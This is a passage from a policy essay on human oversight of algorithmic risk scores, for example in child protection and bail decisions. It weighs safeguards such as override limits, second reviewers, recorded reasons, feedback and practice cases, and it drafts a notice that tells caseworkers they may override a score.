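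1. Most research suggests that people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them.
2. The policies therefore make faulty algorithms look safe, and let agencies and suppliers push the blame for mistakes onto junior staff.

The ICO's recruitment report has an example of the first problem. An employer's software marks candidates red, amber or green, and the hiring manager can read everyone's answers. The manager was trained to review all the scores, but reads the green candidates' answers and rejects the red candidates after a glance. The ICO treats those rejections as fully automated, even though a person clicked the button. A notice wouldn't have helped this manager much, because the obstacle was the number of applications.

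The usual answer is that overseers must know they can override the system, though this knowledge isn't enough on its own. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, for example, lists it as a requirement separate from competence. Gaube and colleagues don't name it, but they think oversight must be explicitly assigned, and that overseers must understand when to act and have enough control to do so. If a caseworker has heard a child describe abuse but thinks a risk score of 2 is binding, the child won't get a visit, however much skill and time the caseworker has.

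This answers Green's first criticism fairly well, because he didn't claim that overseers would do better in ignorance. The evidence is also less one-sided now than in 2022. The results for most of the bail judges and most of the programmers supervising a coding agent support him, but the Allegheny workers caught many faulty scores, and the vending-machine workers beat the software once they had to ration their overrides. The better overseers often had information that the system lacked. Similarly, the ICO says that, legally, a review may not be meaningful if the reviewer sees only the data the system used.

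Green's second criticism is harder to answer, and a notice arguably makes the problem worse. An agency can easily put one sentence on a screen and, after a disaster, point to it and say that the caseworker was in charge. Gaube and colleagues share this concern about people who are responsible for preventing harm but have no real means to do it.

Green wants agencies to keep human oversight, but he also wants them to justify in writing why they need an algorithm, with evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, and then to get public approval before using the algorithm. An agency that relied on a notice would fail the evidence requirement today, since nobody appears to have published an experiment on one. It could meet the requirement with evidence about the whole arrangement, such as how many planted errors its staff catch.

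### Seven safeguards

The table compares seven ways to limit the misuse that might follow when an agency does give notice. There is no published evidence on how any of them works when combined with a notice to AI overseers, so the table's ratings rely on evidence from people who already knew about their power, or from mock jurors.

| Safeguard | Overuse | Abuse | Risk to right overrides | Evidence |
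|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the number of overrides | Reduces it | Little effect | High when errors come in clusters | One randomised trial, on vending machines |
| Automatic screening | Reduces some | Little effect, unless it looks for suspicious patterns | High when the overseer has new information | Two randomised trials, with mixed results |
| Second reviewer | Should reduce it | Should reduce it, unless both share the prejudice | Moderate | Effect of approval not tested separately |
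| Recorded reasons | Reduces it if giving a reason takes effort | Reduces it only if someone reads them | High if agreeing needs no reason | Hospital logs and surveys |
| Feedback on past overrides | Probably reduces it | Little effect, unless it compares groups of people | Low, but high if only some mistakes come to light | Suggestive studies at Zara and with programmers |
| Practice on known errors | Could reduce it by raising skill | None | Low | Lasting effect untested |
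| Wording with grounds and a caution | Probably reduces it | Might reduce it | Moderate | Mock juries, untested with AI |

Limits on the number of overrides have the best evidence, but it comes from vending machines, where a worker's mistake about a product does little harm. A limit also works best when the software's errors are spread out. During Allegheny County's database fault, a worker with two overrides a day could have used them up by mid-morning. It could help to ask for a colleague's agreement after the second override instead of refusing the third, but nobody seems to have tested this in a trial. A limit also wouldn't stop abuse, since a worker with a grudge against one family needs only one override.

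Automatic screening is partly circular. Zalando's ranking was good at finding the overrides that its own forecast supported. The same method would be dangerous in child protection, where a program that blocked the overrides most at odds with the risk score would stop a worker from acting on a serious allegation they had just heard. It would be safer to use screening to choose cases for a second look, or to search for signs that workers are misusing overrides, such as one worker whose dropped reports nearly all involve friends of the local football club. Somebody then has to investigate, which managers in the Oslo hospital pilot seldom did.

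### What a second reviewer would do to the numbers

The earlier worked example suggests what a second reviewer could add. The skilled overseer with the low threshold made 227 overrides, 84 of them right, and left 159 errors.

Suppose an equally skilled colleague reviews those 227 cases with the same low threshold, and an override stands only if both people want it. About 71 right overrides and about 23 wrong ones would stand, leaving 52 errors. That is fewer than the 70 left by one cautious overseer, and the colleague reviews less than a quarter of all the cases.

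This is the best case, because it assumes the two people's mistakes are unrelated, but two caseworkers who read the same file will tend to be wrong about the same families. If the colleague approves everything, the number of errors goes back to 159, which is the risk with batch approvals like Zalando's.

Even in the best case, the second reviewer blocks about 13 correct overrides. If a missed error is ten times as bad as a wrong override, the reviewer raises total harm slightly, from 301 units to about 315. So an agency that worries mainly about missed errors should be reluctant to require approval for overrides.

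An agency could instead require approval for agreeing with the system. Under the AI Act, when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, though EU or national law can waive this for police, border, migration and asylum authorities. Allegheny County's rule about mandatory investigations does the opposite, making it harder to depart from the system's output. Requiring a second signature for a choice will make overseers choose it less often, so the agency should first decide whether it is more worried about them wrongly following the system or wrongly overriding it.

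Requiring a colleague's approval should also reduce abuse, because a worker who wants to drop a report about a friend has to persuade someone else. It fails when the colleague shares the worker's prejudice, as officials in the American South often shared the prejudices of juries. It may also fail when the two have worked together for years and neither wants a quarrel.

### Reasons, feedback and practice

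Most organisations that ask overseers for reasons do so only when they override the system. That makes agreeing easier, and the Norwegian hospital surveys suggest that monitoring can deter conscientious staff without stopping curious ones. It would be fairer to ask for a reason in a random tenth of all decisions, whether or not the overseer overrode the system. If 70 of 1,000 decisions were overrides, staff would explain about 93 agreements and 7 overrides, and nobody could save time by agreeing. This idea is adapted from the flight-simulator study of accountability.

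A supervisor who reads 7 overrides won't learn much about abuse. An agency worried about favouritism could ask for a reason every time in the few kinds of case where staff have the most to gain, such as dropping a report. These proposals are untested, as is the two-question form that would let a worker accept the score but give another reason for departing from it.

There is a better case that feedback improves judgement rather than just making people more cautious. But feedback depends on knowing outcomes, and selective labels hide many of them. If a court sent its judges a monthly list of overrides that went wrong, the list could include mistaken releases but no mistaken detentions, because the court can't observe what detained people would have done if released. A judge who took the list seriously would release fewer people, and so would make more of the errors the court can't see. When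 only one kind of error is visible, giving no feedback might be better than giving honest but partial feedback.

Practice cases avoid this problem because the trainer knows the answers. The ICO warns against relying mainly on training and monitoring to deal with automation bias, and wants organisations to plan for it when they design the system. Still, practice is one of the few safeguards that could help overseers tell bad outputs from good ones. If half of the practice cases contain errors, overseers do best in training by overriding whenever the evidence favours an error, however slightly. For the skilled overseer in the worked example, that means a threshold of 1. In real work, where only 10% of outputs are wrong, the same threshold leaves 159 errors. So trainers should either use a realistic share of errors, which makes sessions long and dull, or tell overseers plainly that errors are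 rarer in real work.

Practice probably also has to continue if alertness fades as quickly as it seemed to among the programmers supervising a coding agent. An agency could slip a planted case into the normal workload every week or so. It is unknown whether this would keep overseers alert for months or just teach them to recognise planted cases.

Feedback and practice do little to prevent the usual kind of abuse. A worker who drops a report to get home early doesn't need to be taught that the score was right. Feedback could help with prejudice that people haven't noticed in themselves, for example by showing a judge how often they overrode the same score for white and for Black defendants. Such a comparison might have surprised the weaker bail judges. This also hasn't been tested, and a judge would need quite a few similar cases for the comparison to be meaningful.

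### A bare notice

Overseers read the notice itself before any of these safeguards come into play, so the wording is the cheapest place to add one. A bare notice for the Colorado teams might read:

> This score is advice. You may decide against it.

Telling overseers "This score is advice" corrects the mistaken belief that the score is binding. Saying nothing leaves that belief in place, and a label such as Allegheny County's "mandatory" can create it. Adding "You may decide against it" permits overseers to override the score without urging them to. The explicit jury instruction went further, which may be why it led to harsher verdicts as well as more lenient ones.

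The wording is "decide against it" rather than "correct it" because a worker may think the score is right and still have a good reason not to send an investigator.

The effect of this notice on AI overseers is untested, and the two mild jury instructions gave conflicting results.

### A notice with grounds and limits

A longer version of the notice is meant to specify which overrides the agency has in mind. Its text is in the left-hand column of the table, read from top to bottom.

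| The notice | Why the clause is there | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| This score is advice. You may decide against it, whether it is high or low. | Mock jurors took permission to be lenient as permission to be harsh, so it is better to say which directions are open. | Mock juries; untested with AI |
| It is based mostly on the family's history and does not use today's allegation. | Good overrides in firms mostly came from information the software lacked. | Supported indirectly; clause untested |
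| Good reasons include new facts, wrong or missing records, and harm that an investigation would do to the child. | Lenders who were told to use private information made useful changes. The last reason lets workers admit to a moral ground instead of disputing the score. | The lenders' trial had no group without the advice |
| A number that merely looks odd is not enough. | Students who adjusted a model's estimates tended to leave the worst ones alone and change better ones. | Clause untested |
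| Your feelings about the family, their background and your workload are not good reasons. | After a nullification instruction, dislike of a victim affected verdicts in a mercy-killing case. | Danger shown once; remedy untested |
| You must still investigate every clear report of sexual abuse. | Permission to set one rule aside might weaken respect for others. | Suggested by mock juries; clause untested |
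| We check a random sample of all decisions, including those that follow the score. | People who had to answer for their overall accuracy showed less automation bias. | Simulated flying; untested here |
| Nobody will be penalised for an honest override that turns out to be wrong. | Fear of blame discourages some overrides, and the ICO recommended such confidence in 2019. | Untested |

The agency's lawyers would have to approve the reasons for overriding. If state law doesn't allow workers to weigh the harm an investigation might do, that harm can't be one of the reasons, and a worker who overrode the system because of it would be abusing the power.

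The clause about odd-looking numbers is the most likely to do damage. An experienced worker's sense that something is off may be the first sign of a real software fault, and following this clause would mean ignoring it. A gentler wording would ask workers to look for the cause before deciding. The closest evidence on urging caution comes from the 1988 jury experiment, in which the prosecutor's reminder reduced both good and bad departures from the law.

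A list of good reasons carries the opposite risk, because workers can use it to find an excuse, much as Norwegian hospital staff picked reasons from lists without much thought. A worker who wants to drop a report can always write that an investigation would upset the child. Asking for the specific fact behind the reason would make this harder, but a worker could still invent one.

The promise about penalties should make a nervous worker more willing to act on a sound doubt, but it also gives a careless worker one less reason to think twice. The word "honest" is meant to exclude abuse. Workers may not trust the promise until they have seen a colleague make a bad mistake and keep their job.

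The notice doesn't say how often the score is wrong, even though students in one of the warning experiments copied far fewer errors when they knew the AI's error rate. This is partly because the agency may not know the rate, and partly because organisations often build on software whose makers tell them little about it. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with an Italian bank on recruitment systems that rely on another company's AI model. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, they conclude that gaps in what the model's maker discloses can make it hard for the employer to oversee the resulting system. An agency with a reliable figure should probably include it.

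Length is also a problem. The full notice runs to more than 100 words, and a team that has only minutes for each family won't read it every morning. Most mock juries seem to have overlooked even the much shorter Maryland instruction. A sensible compromise would be to go through the long notice in training, with examples, and show only the bare notice on the screen. But workers might then remember the permission and forget the limits.

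An agency could test the long notice by adding a group that receives it to the experiment proposed earlier, with its planted errors and matched files. If the notice reduced unequal treatment of the matched files, the clause about feelings and background would be worth keeping. If it reduced only the number of overrides, the agency would have to check the planted errors to see whether the notice had discouraged justified overrides.
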